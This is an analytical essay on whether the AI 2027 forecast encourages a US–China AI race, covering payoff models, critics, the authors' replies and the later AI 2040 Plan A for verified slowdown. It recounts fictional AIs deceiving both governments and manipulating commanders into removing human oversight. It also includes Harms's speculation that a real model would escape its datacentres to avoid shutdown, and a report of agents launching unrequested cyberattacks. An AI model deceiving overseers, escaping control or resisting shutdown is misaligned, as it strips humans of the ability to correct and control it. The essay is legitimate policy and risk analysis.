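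A score of −10 for a mutual race assumes that it is certain to end in disaster, which few people believe. But the warning can affect the decision to race at much lower odds. If disaster scores −10 and a mutual race without one scores 2, the average score for a mutual race falls below 0 once the chance of disaster is above one in six. Above that chance, a government that is sure its rival will race should let the rival win.

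Some governments would not hold back, because they consider defeat as bad as extinction. If defeat also scores −10, restraint is worth 14*p* − 10 and racing is worth 15*p* − 10, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back. Racing is then better whenever *p* is above zero, so the fear of catastrophe gives no reason for restraint. Similarly, a team with an enmity of 1 in the Oxford model considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Chicken also rewards whoever looks more reckless, because a government that convinces its rival it will race no matter what may make the rival give up.

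So far, a lone racer has faced no risk of losing control of its AI. Suppose instead that it loses control with probability *q* and then scores −10. Racing alone is now worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*. This is less than the 4 for mutual restraint once *q* is above one in fifteen, or about 7%. At 10%, racing alone scores 3.5. The disaster would also harm the country that held back, so its score falls from 0 to −1. A mutual race still scores −10, so restraint is now better at every value of *p*. Even a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction would have no reason to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

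It therefore matters a lot whether a country racing alone would lose control, as well as what would happen if both raced. The people building the AI can partly influence *q*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A lone developer has more time for all three than one with a rival close behind, though this helps only if it uses the time.

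### Slowing down by the size of the lead

Amodei's position shows how someone can fear a Chinese victory and still want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that companies should slow the growth of its capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan would place outside evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

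Amodei's fear of China limits how far the first two steps can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, quotes his view that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk the misalignment that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided it, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they are ahead.

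This is very close to the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a safe lead lets the leader take precautions. Amodei thinks it makes sense to protect the lead, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. But in the model, the safety level the leader can maintain is Δ/*e*, the gap divided by enmity, so enmity matters as much as the gap. If export controls widened the gap by 20% and raised enmity by 30%, the leader could maintain less safety than before.

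The Chinese reaction suggests that enmity is a real drawback. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", and that a Chinese technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, accused Amodei of wanting China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. A freelance policy adviser made a similar complaint in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The adviser cited a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, but admitted that political leaders may behave differently.

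Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he disputes that a lead in AI necessarily brings domination. A country might have the best model for mathematics while its rival has more robots, better factories or stronger cyber defences, and drones need minerals, energy and assembly lines as well as software. He argues that what matters is a specific gap, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side can't detect or recover from, and how long that gap lasts. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it had little time left to respond, and cites a 2025 report suggesting that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent.

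These are good objections to treating every Chinese advance as an emergency. They are weaker against Amodei's more limited claim, because he could accept that domination is unlikely and still think the risk too great to ignore. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting about misalignment whenever he discusses China. That is not quite fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes begins with the risk that Chinese projects would build misaligned AI. Bauschard makes a better point when he asks why Amodei assumes that American companies would keep control of systems that powerful.

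Much of this matters less if the United States is far enough ahead. *America First*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and discusses whether that country could slow down alone. Other critics think Amodei is already too willing to slow down. Leavy (2026) prefers Donald Trump's instincts about the race to Amodei's in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

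A lead also makes a treaty harder to reach, because the two sides no longer want the same terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. If a deal that kept China second were worth 1 to Beijing instead of 4, and a mutual race were still worth 2, China would race even if it trusted the Americans completely. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's progress, to make racing less attractive to Beijing, and offer a deal that binds both sides.

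### Making victory less decisive

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions whether the winner would get decisive power. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He argues that if the story's AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the world's second-best AI could surely install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

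His main example is the biological attack that kills almost everyone in the race ending. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18, more than enough to stop measles. Constant genetic monitoring could also detect a pathogen that spreads unnoticed before it had infected the world. He argues that an AI might not attack if it expected the attack to partly fail, though he doesn't claim that people would easily win such a war.

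Buterin expects AI to help defenders in computing as well, because developers could use it to find bugs in their code before releasing it. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have their own AI systems that are loyal to them and can check what a more powerful system tells them.

These defences work only if the leader doesn't already control them. Local authorities have to run their own security, and people outside the leading project need AI that is not too far behind. Buterin therefore thinks one dominant AI would be dangerous, since nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. He concludes that "we must race to beat China" is a riskier attitude than its supporters realise. He still wants to slow superintelligence down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

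Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and timing is a serious problem for them. Buildings need years to get new ventilation, and he admits that his case is stronger if superintelligence arrives later than 2027. Spreading AI more widely also narrows the gap between the leader and everyone else, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a narrower gap makes the leader less careful. But losing would matter less to a country that could defend itself, so enmity should fall too. Whether the leader ends up more careful depends on whether enmity falls faster than the gap.

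Better defences would also change the payoffs between governments. A country that could protect itself would lose less if its rival raced alone, and the rival would gain less. If those defences lowered the score for racing alone from 5 back to 3, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game again, and a believable promise of restraint would regain its value.

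## What does the story itself suggest about racing?

Most of the reasons to race in AI 2027 appear before the committee votes on Agent-4, while most of the reasons to hold back appear in the race ending. Readers of the website choose an ending when they reach the vote, so some will have read only one.

### Before the vote

China's theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 is probably the most memorable argument for racing, and the failed American response strengthens it. The retaliatory cyberattacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a heavily guarded site with no outside connections. If sabotage doesn't work, staying ahead looks like the only protection left, and the lead is narrow. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, with AI making OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster.

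Both governments in the story think that even a small lead matters. American defence officials wonder whether being six months ahead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Chinese leaders conclude that small differences in AI will soon mean critical gaps in military power. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the White House has to keep developing stronger AI or lose catastrophically to China, but they add "in their eyes", which makes it clear that this is the officials' opinion. A month later, OpenBrain's safety team asks to shelve Agent-4, and AI 2027 says that pausing alone "could hand the AI lead to China", and control over the future with it. The passage is about the company's leaders, so this is probably their view, but nothing marks it as theirs, and an official reading it could easily take it for the authors' own forecast.

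American companies also have reason to fear coming second. In July, OpenBrain's domestic rivals ask for rules to slow it down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. In August, the White House draws up a plan to take the rivals' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead is threatened. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. An executive at a real company might conclude that the government would let only the leading company keep its chips.

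The same chapters also show some of the harm racing does. When the government demands security clearances, people at OpenBrain who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence because their superiors fear they will become whistleblowers. American diplomats consider what an AI treaty might look like, but officials would rather increase their lead, and China's overtures come to nothing. After the leak about Agent-4, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins them. China has therefore asked for restraint twice before the committee votes, though a sceptical American could reply that any country in second place would want the leader to stop.

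### What happens if the Americans press on

In the race ending, the United States does what advocates of racing recommend, and at first this works. By November its lead over China has grown from two months to three. The Chinese leader, frightened of both American power and misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a mutual pause, and most of the American public favours negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to continue. A month later, people have probably lost their last chance to control their own future, although the United States is still ahead of China.

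Fear of China then helps the misaligned AI gain power. In 2028 Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designed, convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America. The American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions, and both countries build up their forces extremely fast. The following year the two countries agree to stop and replace their AIs with a joint one, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves.

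This is AI 2027's strongest passage against racing. A reader who takes it seriously should be suspicious of anyone, human or AI, who cites a foreign threat as a reason for fewer checks. But the passage comes well after the vote, and a reader who chose the other ending may never see it.

The vote is close enough to make the disaster look avoidable. If two of the ten committee members had changed sides, OpenBrain would have slowed down.

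### The two endings compared

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **What OpenBrain does with Agent-4** | Keeps using it | Restricts it, then shuts it down |
| **American lead by the end of 2027** | Grows to about three months | Disappears |
| **China's request for a mutual slowdown** | The President refuses | The two governments fail to agree |
| **Superintelligence in America** | December 2027, misaligned | April 2028, obeys the committee |
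| **China's AI** | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| **Eventual deal** | The AIs deceive both countries | The AIs strike a secret bargain at China's expense |
| **What happens to China** | Almost everyone dies | Its AI helps to bring down the government |

In both endings, China would like to pause but doesn't. In the slowdown ending, the two governments hold talks, but neither wants to be seen to give in, and neither is sure it could catch the other cheating. The talks fail, and DeepCent can't slow down alone without falling further behind. Its leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own AI is misaligned too. They choose a safety method that they expect to take very little time, and it fails. DeepCent makes much the same mistake as OpenBrain does in the race ending.

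In AI 2027, the United States recovers from its pause because it has far more computing power than China. It starts two months ahead, but OpenBrain "burned their lead" by going back to a less capable design that was easier to check, and by December the two sides have AI of similar ability. The President then uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading domestic rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which gives it five times as much as China. By February, AI makes OpenBrain's research 200 times faster and DeepCent's 150 times faster, while American cyberattacks and the defences they force on China slow the Chinese project by 40%.

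A policymaker could take from this the fairly hawkish lesson that a country should collect enough computing power to catch up after a pause, then pause briefly. This is close to Amodei's view that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they are ahead. Someone who accepted this lesson would want stricter safety checks, but also export controls and a single national champion.

The slowdown also delays superintelligence by only about four months compared with the race ending. In April, some people at OpenBrain beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. Two months earlier, OpenBrain's AI had set out the President's main options: hold back and let China win, race hard, or make a deal. He chose to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", which a footnote traces to the investor Marc Andreessen. His gamble succeeds, and within a few years China has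 a new government and the United States obviously controls a new world government.

The happier ending is better evidence than anything in the race ending for the objection that the scenario encourages racing. AI 2027 says its authors don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, but a reader could fairly conclude from the happier one that racing works after one good safety check.

### Does safety mean American victory?

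The blogger SE Gyges found this suspiciously convenient for the United States. In the story, Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI has a chance of being aligned, so worrying about safety and wanting America to win amount to the same thing. Gyges called the result "pro-OpenAI, overwhelmingly pro-America". Gyges argued that readers who didn't already care about AI safety would take in the thriller about China and miss the warning, and cited Vance's response as an example.

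Gyges also read AI 2027 as something like a pitch for OpenAI. OpenBrain resembles the company, and AI 2027 seemed to settle each uncertain question the way OpenAI would like. For example, its forecast of when AI will automate coding relies partly on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. Gyges doubted that high scores would lead to much faster research, but pointed out that a company selling those models would gain enormously if they did. In the scenario, the government even closes OpenBrain's competitors and lets OpenBrain absorb their staff and hardware.

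Gyges claimed that years of working at OpenAI had shaped what Kokotajlo found plausible, but considered him sincere and did not think OpenAI had paid for any of this. Gyges argued that OpenAI benefits from talk of an arms race because such talk helps justify public funding and light regulation.

The commenter S.K. defended AI 2027 in an exchange with Gyges, arguing that the story's outcome depends on whether the American committee decides to slow down, and that who builds the first superintelligence matters much less than whether it is aligned. In S.K.'s view, DeepCent would probably still build something like Agent-4 if a civil war destroyed every American AI company. S.K. also argued that if China had aligned its AI and America had not, the American AI would either destroy the world or sell the Earth to the Chinese Communist Party.

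Gyges is right that no Chinese AI in the story is aligned. But the United States achieves both safety and victory only in the slowdown ending. In the race ending, it keeps its lead over China and its people die anyway. That outcome would be out of place in propaganda for an American victory.

S.K. is right that the leader's caution separates the two endings. However, the United States leads at the moment of decision in both, so the endings can't show what would happen if China were ahead or were the careful one. To reach S.K.'s conclusion from the story, a reader has to realise that a Chinese developer would find it just as hard as OpenBrain to check what goals its AI had learned. That inference is sound, but it takes more effort than noticing which country wins. S.K. admitted not knowing how to make the point unmistakable. One suggestion was a story in which the heroes neglect alignment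 and the villains don't.

The comparison with a pitch for OpenAI is less convincing. OpenBrain hides its best models from the public, ignores its safety team and, in one ending, builds the AI that leads to human extinction. In the other, some of the people who control its AI fantasise about taking over the world. Another commenter, who knew Kokotajlo, replied that Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views before joining OpenAI and that most of the main authors had never worked there. Gyges's argument about the scenario's assumptions is stronger. A company that wanted government support would want officials to believe that AI will soon automate research and that computing power decides who wins. But the authors may believe these things because they find the evidence persuasive, and readers can't tell from the text where those beliefs came from.

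At least one of the convenient assumptions was not essential. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. If OpenBrain alone paused for a few months, it would lose its lead. To pause without falling behind, it would need an agreement with both competitors or a government order that stopped all three companies.

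### If only the race ending is realistic

Some readers who share the authors' fears don't believe in the slowdown ending. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, gives a personal view in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Harms praises the scenario and has recommended it to many people, but thinks the race ending is its only realistic path. Harms argues that the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles" and is best read as an "exercise in hope".

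Harms expects a tighter race than AI 2027 depicts, with China possibly level or even ahead by August 2027. If either country stopped and went back to an older model, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, people who wanted to continue would take the models to other countries and start again there. Harms also doubts that the American or Chinese leader would take misalignment seriously enough to build a different kind of AI. Both are used to managing people, so they would probably just ask for better oversight.

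The AI might not cooperate either. Harms points out that a real Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 online and would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would probably escape its datacentres as a precaution. If so, publishing the slowdown ending has made that ending slightly less likely.

Harms does not support every part of the case for racing. Harms thinks Chinese leaders are fairly comfortable following close behind and probably won't have used up their spies stealing a model by February 2027. If Harms is right, China is less determined than it is in AI 2027, but also harder to leave behind.

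A reader who accepts all of this can no longer hope to pause briefly, fix the AI and then win. Harms thinks that only a global moratorium seems likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. If any race kills everyone, whoever is ahead, mutual restraint scores 4 on the scale used earlier and every other outcome scores −10. Racing always scores −10, while restraint scores 14*p* − 10, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, so restraint is better unless the rival is certain to race.

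However, restraint has only a small advantage when *p* is small. At a *p* of 5%, restraint scores −9.3. A company that expected a point's worth of profit or fame before the disaster would score −9 by racing, so it would race. Harms's reading therefore encourages restraint only among people who think a moratorium has a reasonable chance. Those who consider it hopeless may decide that their own restraint would make no difference.

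Harms knows that forecasts like this could help bring about a bad future, and says it is very important not to assume that everyone must race or that countries can't make binding agreements. But Harms also thinks forecasters should tell the truth, and finds the race ending much more truthful than the slowdown. People might give up racing if the reasons it is a bad strategy became common knowledge, and MIRI's essay ends with the hope that documents like AI 2027 will help.

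### The pause that never happens

The governments in AI 2027 never negotiate a pause while people are still firmly in charge. They sign treaties only after both countries have superhuman AI, and the AIs do the real bargaining. In the race ending, the AIs deceive both governments. In the slowdown ending, the American AI tells the White House about its secret bargain, but the Chinese leaders believe they have signed a fair peace treaty when their own AI has betrayed them. A reader could conclude that treaties are either impossible or dangerous to sign.

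AI 2027 does take the practical side of an agreement seriously. A box in the slowdown ending explains how each country could check that the other was complying. Inspectors could confirm that AI chips were switched off, or the chips could carry tamper-resistant devices that reported how they were being used. Each side would assume the other had a few secret datacentres, but a datacentre with 5% of the original computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so cheating would bring little advantage for some time. According to the box, the countries fail to agree more because of politics than because of technology. Readers who open the box may find a treaty easier to imagine, but it is much easier to skip than the theft of Agent-2, which is part of the plot.

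The missing pause should also affect American and Chinese readers differently. An American who reads carefully has a reason to raise *p*, because China repeatedly asks for restraint. A Chinese reader has good reason to lower *p*, because the Americans turn down one offer after another, plan strikes on Chinese datacentres and, in the ending where things go well, replace the Chinese government. If people judged their rivals by this story alone, it would encourage racing more in Beijing than in Washington.

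*AI 2027* could have included a third ending in which the President accepts the Chinese offer of November 2027, even if its authors thought a negotiated pause too unlikely to predict. They later wrote a separate scenario built around an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their new plan recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

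## How have the authors answered the objection?

AI 2027 included a first answer before anyone had raised the objection. In a box near the top of the website, headed "What is this?", Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. In footnote 4, attached to that passage, they add that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation because they want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "we emphatically are not doing this". They hope that what they depict will not happen.

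The authors repeat at the bottom of the page that the story is a forecast. They call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through", thanks to luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

AI 2027 states in the box that its authors aren't recommending a race, but their hope that the story won't come true is easier to miss because it is in the footnote. In a review for MIRI, Max Harms, who admired the scenario, raised a similar problem with another caveat. Harms wished the authors had warned more visibly that people would probably look back on the story and think it had moved too fast, because that warning was "tucked away" in places such as a footnote.

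### Huang's complaint and Kokotajlo's reply

Saffron Huang knew about the disclaimers when she criticised AI 2027 in April 2025. She objected that they did little to stop the story from seeming inevitable, especially to the many readers who had not thought much about AI. She argued that if the authors wanted a different future, they should have drawn attention to "points of leverage for human agency", the places where somebody could change the outcome. She called the attempt to predict AI accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes".

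Huang expanded on this in a conversation with Jessica Dai of the magazine Reboot. Huang would have preferred the team to set out the main causes of AI progress and explain what people could do to change its direction. She works on AI's effects on society, but found nothing in the story she could use. A friend of hers in AI safety found it depressing. She also disliked how much depended on the committee's 6–4 vote, because it suggested that two people would decide the fate of the universe.

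She thought the authors were sending mixed signals about how sure they were, because they drew a specific line on a graph and then said the margin of error was very wide. By then the line had anchored readers' expectations, and she wondered why the authors had chosen that line over a completely different one. She added that people who played the team's war games had made decisions and seen what followed, while readers of AI 2027 saw only the path the authors had chosen.

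Huang's friend is only one reader, and a discouraged safety researcher doesn't make anyone build AI faster. But discouragement could still contribute to a race if the people most likely to argue for restraint decided that arguing was pointless.

Kokotajlo answered Huang online. By her account, he said the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't think the scenario would influence events that much. He said the team would offer a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and that these would make more sense to people who already understood where the world was heading by default. He also assumed there were "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes.

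Huang said this made sense but thought he probably underrated his own influence. She asked why the team had not waited until the recommendations were ready and released everything together. She also warned that a public conversation could make everyone panic and achieve nothing else.

### The bus driver

Kokotajlo went into more detail in a mid-2025 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Sun asked about two ways the story might make itself true. One was that AI systems might read it during training and learn that AIs are supposed to take over. He was not very worried about this. If a company's AI would seize power because of a story in its training data, he said, the company had built it so badly that something else would probably go wrong anyway. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket, where you should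 remove the raccoons but still shouldn't board.

He took the other possibility, that the story might encourage a race, much more seriously. He expected AI companies to put AI 2027 in their pitches to investors to raise more money and go faster. He also thought they would probably cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or a less careful competitor. He said the worry "does keep me up at night a bit".

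He argued that the companies would only be using AI 2027 to justify what they already wanted to do, and would have found other reasons without it. He also thought the benefits were well worth the risk, because people who understood the danger might avoid it. He said he would feel silly telling everyone on a bus that they were heading off a cliff but mustn't mention it in case the driver accelerated, when their best hope was to get the driver to brake.

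The comparison works well for a single bus, but an AI race has several, and each driver is watching the others. A warning that makes one driver brake may make another speed up, especially if the second hears only that the first is going very fast.

In *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, the commenter S.K. cited footnote 4 in defence of AI 2027. The footnote is a good answer to anyone who says the authors want a race, but Huang's complaint was about the story's effect on readers, whatever the authors wanted. A story can have that effect even if its authors mean well, just as in Merton's example a depositor who warns her friends out of kindness does as much damage to the bank as one who spreads the rumour out of spite.

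The authors' intentions do affect how they respond to criticism. People who dread the future they predict have a reason to correct a harmful impression, while a company that profits from it has a reason to leave it alone.

Kokotajlo's expectation that the scenario will have little influence is compatible with his hope for a broad public debate if the scenario's effect depends on what readers already believe. An executive who already has many reasons to hurry will hardly be moved by one more, but a voter who has never heard of misaligned AI may learn a lot. The AI Futures Project's stated priorities fit this view. A team member wrote on the project's blog that getting the ideas right comes first and explaining them to a wide audience comes second. Reaching particular powerful groups is "maybe third priority", although the team does talk to people in government.

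But some powerful readers are as new to the subject as voters are. One more argument could sway an official who has not yet decided whether China is racing. An executive who has already decided to hurry still has to persuade investors, regulators and the company's safety staff, and a warning from someone who gave up a job at OpenAI may help with that more than anything the company could write.

Kokotajlo also underestimated how widely the story would spread. In August 2026 he told a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that AI 2027 "blew up bigger than expected". He was pleased and thought it had helped the debate. But the story's fame weakened the defence that it would have little influence.

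### Fifteen months without a remedy

The team published its recommendations in July 2026, fifteen months after AI 2027. It could hardly have had them ready at the start, because AI 2027 had taken about five people more than half a year of full-time work, and the recommendations then took the team most of another year. If it had held back the warning until the recommendations were ready, readers would have had much less time to act before the crisis, which the scenario places in 2027.

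Huang's suggestion of a joint release would therefore have needed another year, but a proposal from Dai could have met much of her complaint with a page or two of notes. Dai proposed that the authors mark each critical turning point in the story and name what a government or company could have done there to change the outcome. The team already had suitable material from one of its war games, in which players asked their AIs to invent reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese leaders could then prove to each other every day that they knew of no cheating on a treaty. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this could allow a degree of coordination that had not been possible before.

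For fifteen months, readers who wanted to know what the authors recommended had little besides two endings that the authors did not fully endorse and an invitation to write a better scenario. The team received about 15 scenarios in response, and Kokotajlo thought most were poor. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance, and he marked it down for plausibility. He had hoped that a collection of rival scenarios would stop people treating any one as certain.

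The delay had some benefit for the authors, because their recommendations reached readers who had seen some of their forecasts come true. Scott Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting the early-2026 rise of AI coding agents. But the American government had declared a race for global dominance in July 2025, a year before the authors had an alternative to offer. Nobody can know whether an earlier plan would have changed that.

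In mid-2025, Kokotajlo intended to add the recommendations to AI 2027. The website would have had four endings, with the two new ones branching off before the committee's vote. This would have answered Huang directly, because a reader following the race would have come across a way out of it. The team instead published the plan on a separate website, which AI 2027 now links to at the top of the page.

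### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is another long scenario, but its authors describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt the recommended policy, Plan A, though they do try to predict what would happen if governments did. Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040* but is not listed as an author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it normally would, which includes trying to thwart America.

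Without a deal, superintelligence in this scenario would arrive in 2030. By 2028, AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans:

| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | Races as fast as it can | No |
| **C** | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead | No |
| **B** | Slows down a little more and holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
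| **A** | Slows down under mutual inspection | Yes |
| **S** | Shuts down the development of more powerful AI | Yes |

The next president chooses Plan A, and in 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

The deal depends on controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. Inspectors from both countries would follow each new chip from the factory to a datacentre that the other side could audit. They would trace older chips through sales records. The biggest datacentres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The team estimates that inspectors could account for about 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new datacentre, according to the summary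 of an interview with Kokotajlo that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours.

Some datacentres would be used only to answer customers' questions, and these conversations would stay as private as they are now. Engineers could limit the connections between the chips there to make training a new model very inefficient. Developers would do all their training and research in other datacentres, and would have to publish everything they did there, including how they trained each model. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous methods themselves without relying on one regulator, and companies in many countries could use the published work to catch up with the leaders.

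AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, when the two governments would halt it at about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on the alignment problem under heavy guard. If they hadn't solved it by 2040, the halt could continue. Alexander gives several reasons for not planning a much longer halt. He says arms control agreements tend to break down, citing New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia and the United States let expire in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also be able to build a superintelligence in secret, though the team calculates that this would take more than a decade.

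Even with this slowdown, change would feel extremely fast. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year in the mid-2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work. The authors want to persuade people who fear that caution would mean giving up the benefits of AI.

### Why Plan A is a better answer than the disclaimers

Huang asked what the authors wanted, where people could intervene and why international coordination played so small a part. AI 2040 answers all three questions. The story centres on the President's choice, and the authors name the options they think are worse. They also state near the beginning that they don't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or people to keep effective control of their AIs if the race continues. A hurried reader is much more likely to see this than footnote 4 of AI 2027.

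Plan A also addresses the reasons for racing. In the assurance game described earlier, each side scores 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. Suppose inspectors catch any cheating at once, and the other side then races too. A government that cheats scores 2, because it can no longer race alone. One that keeps the deal scores 4 if its rival also keeps it and 2 if its rival cheats. Keeping the deal is therefore never worse than cheating, however little the two governments trust each other. Alexander calls this a "trustless" agreement. Real inspectors would take time and miss some things, so the governments would still need a little trust, but much less than in the original game, where each needed to see a two-in-three chance that the other would show restraint.

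Publishing research would also make winning the race less valuable. If everyone can read the leader's methods, its advantage comes mostly from having more chips, which inspectors can count.

Plan A would, however, put dozens of companies close together at the frontier, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds that crowded, close races are usually the most dangerous. This arrangement is safe only while the limits on the companies' pace hold. If the limits failed, the companies would be in a closer race than before.

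In a related objection, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that governments should restrict what AI researchers can publish, because someone might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware and tell everyone. A team member replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and that restricting speech is generally bad, but added that the team was open to something stricter if the political will appeared. Plan A includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but open research would still spread whatever researchers found.

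### Destroying the datacentres

The authors propose to deal with a possible collapse of the deal through what they call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would each be able to destroy the datacentres built after the agreement, including the other side's.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after a few years of Plan A, the world might have 100 times as many AI chips as at the start of the deal. He estimates that ten times the computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and 100 times the power about ten times faster. If a war over Taiwan then ended the deal, a step to superintelligence that would have taken a year when the deal began might take only five weeks. Destroying the new datacentres would return both countries to roughly the computing power they started with.

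He thinks that governments in that position might fire missiles at each other's datacentres anyway, which could lead to a world war. Built-in kill switches would give them a less violent option. In case someone tampered with the switches, the team also has what he calls a "very dumb non-technical mechanism". The United States would build its new datacentres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If war seemed likely, each country could easily seize the other's datacentres, so the owners would destroy their chips first.

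This part of Plan A might not reassure everyone, though it removes much of the reward for breaking the deal, since a country that cheated would quickly lose most of its computing power. Using the switches in peacetime would invite retaliation and wreck both economies, but the two countries would not necessarily lose equally. The United States had far more chips when the deal began, so a return to the old stock might suit Washington better than Beijing. A Chinese official might worry that an American president would use the switches if China began to catch up. Kokotajlo regards the arrangement as a fail-safe and says that Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk.

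The threat may also become better known than the reasons for it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that most people who discussed the plan would not read it, and would reduce it to about five points, including the mutual threat. Vitalik Buterin, who had criticised AI 2027 for making its leading AI so dominant, was fairly positive about the idea. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, he said it was better for a few governments to be able to shut down computing for everyone than to be able to punish others while exempting themselves.

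### Would anyone sign it?

The most common political objection is that neither government would accept the deal. Mowshowitz collected several versions. One commentator, Yishan, thought China might accept equality with America in AI but would never sign a deal that locked in American superiority. Another, Prakash, agreed and added that America would insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no terms would be acceptable to both countries. Kyle Corbitt could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of datacentres in their country, especially if they learned that the planners had chosen Canada because it was easy to attack.

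Alexander argues that China would have reason to agree to a deal, because it would be getting a tie in a race it was losing and its leaders would share some of America's fears about losing control and social disruption. This is plausible, and it fits Salib's argument that China will reject any deal that keeps it in second place. But a tie would be harder for the United States to accept, because it would be giving up a lead that Kokotajlo puts at about six months. American officials would have to believe that racing was dangerous enough to justify this.

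In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the authors wanted to test a policy by working through it in detail, but simply stipulated the most difficult part, the political change on which it depends. He also points out that individual authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%.

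Friedman is right that the scenario is poor evidence that America would sign. It is better evidence about what would happen afterwards, because the authors tried to make America's rivals behave realistically. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the plan contains "only half of a deal", because it explains how governments would see what everyone was doing but gives them no procedure for deciding what to allow. One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and invited critics to suggest a better system. The author argued that openness and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came.

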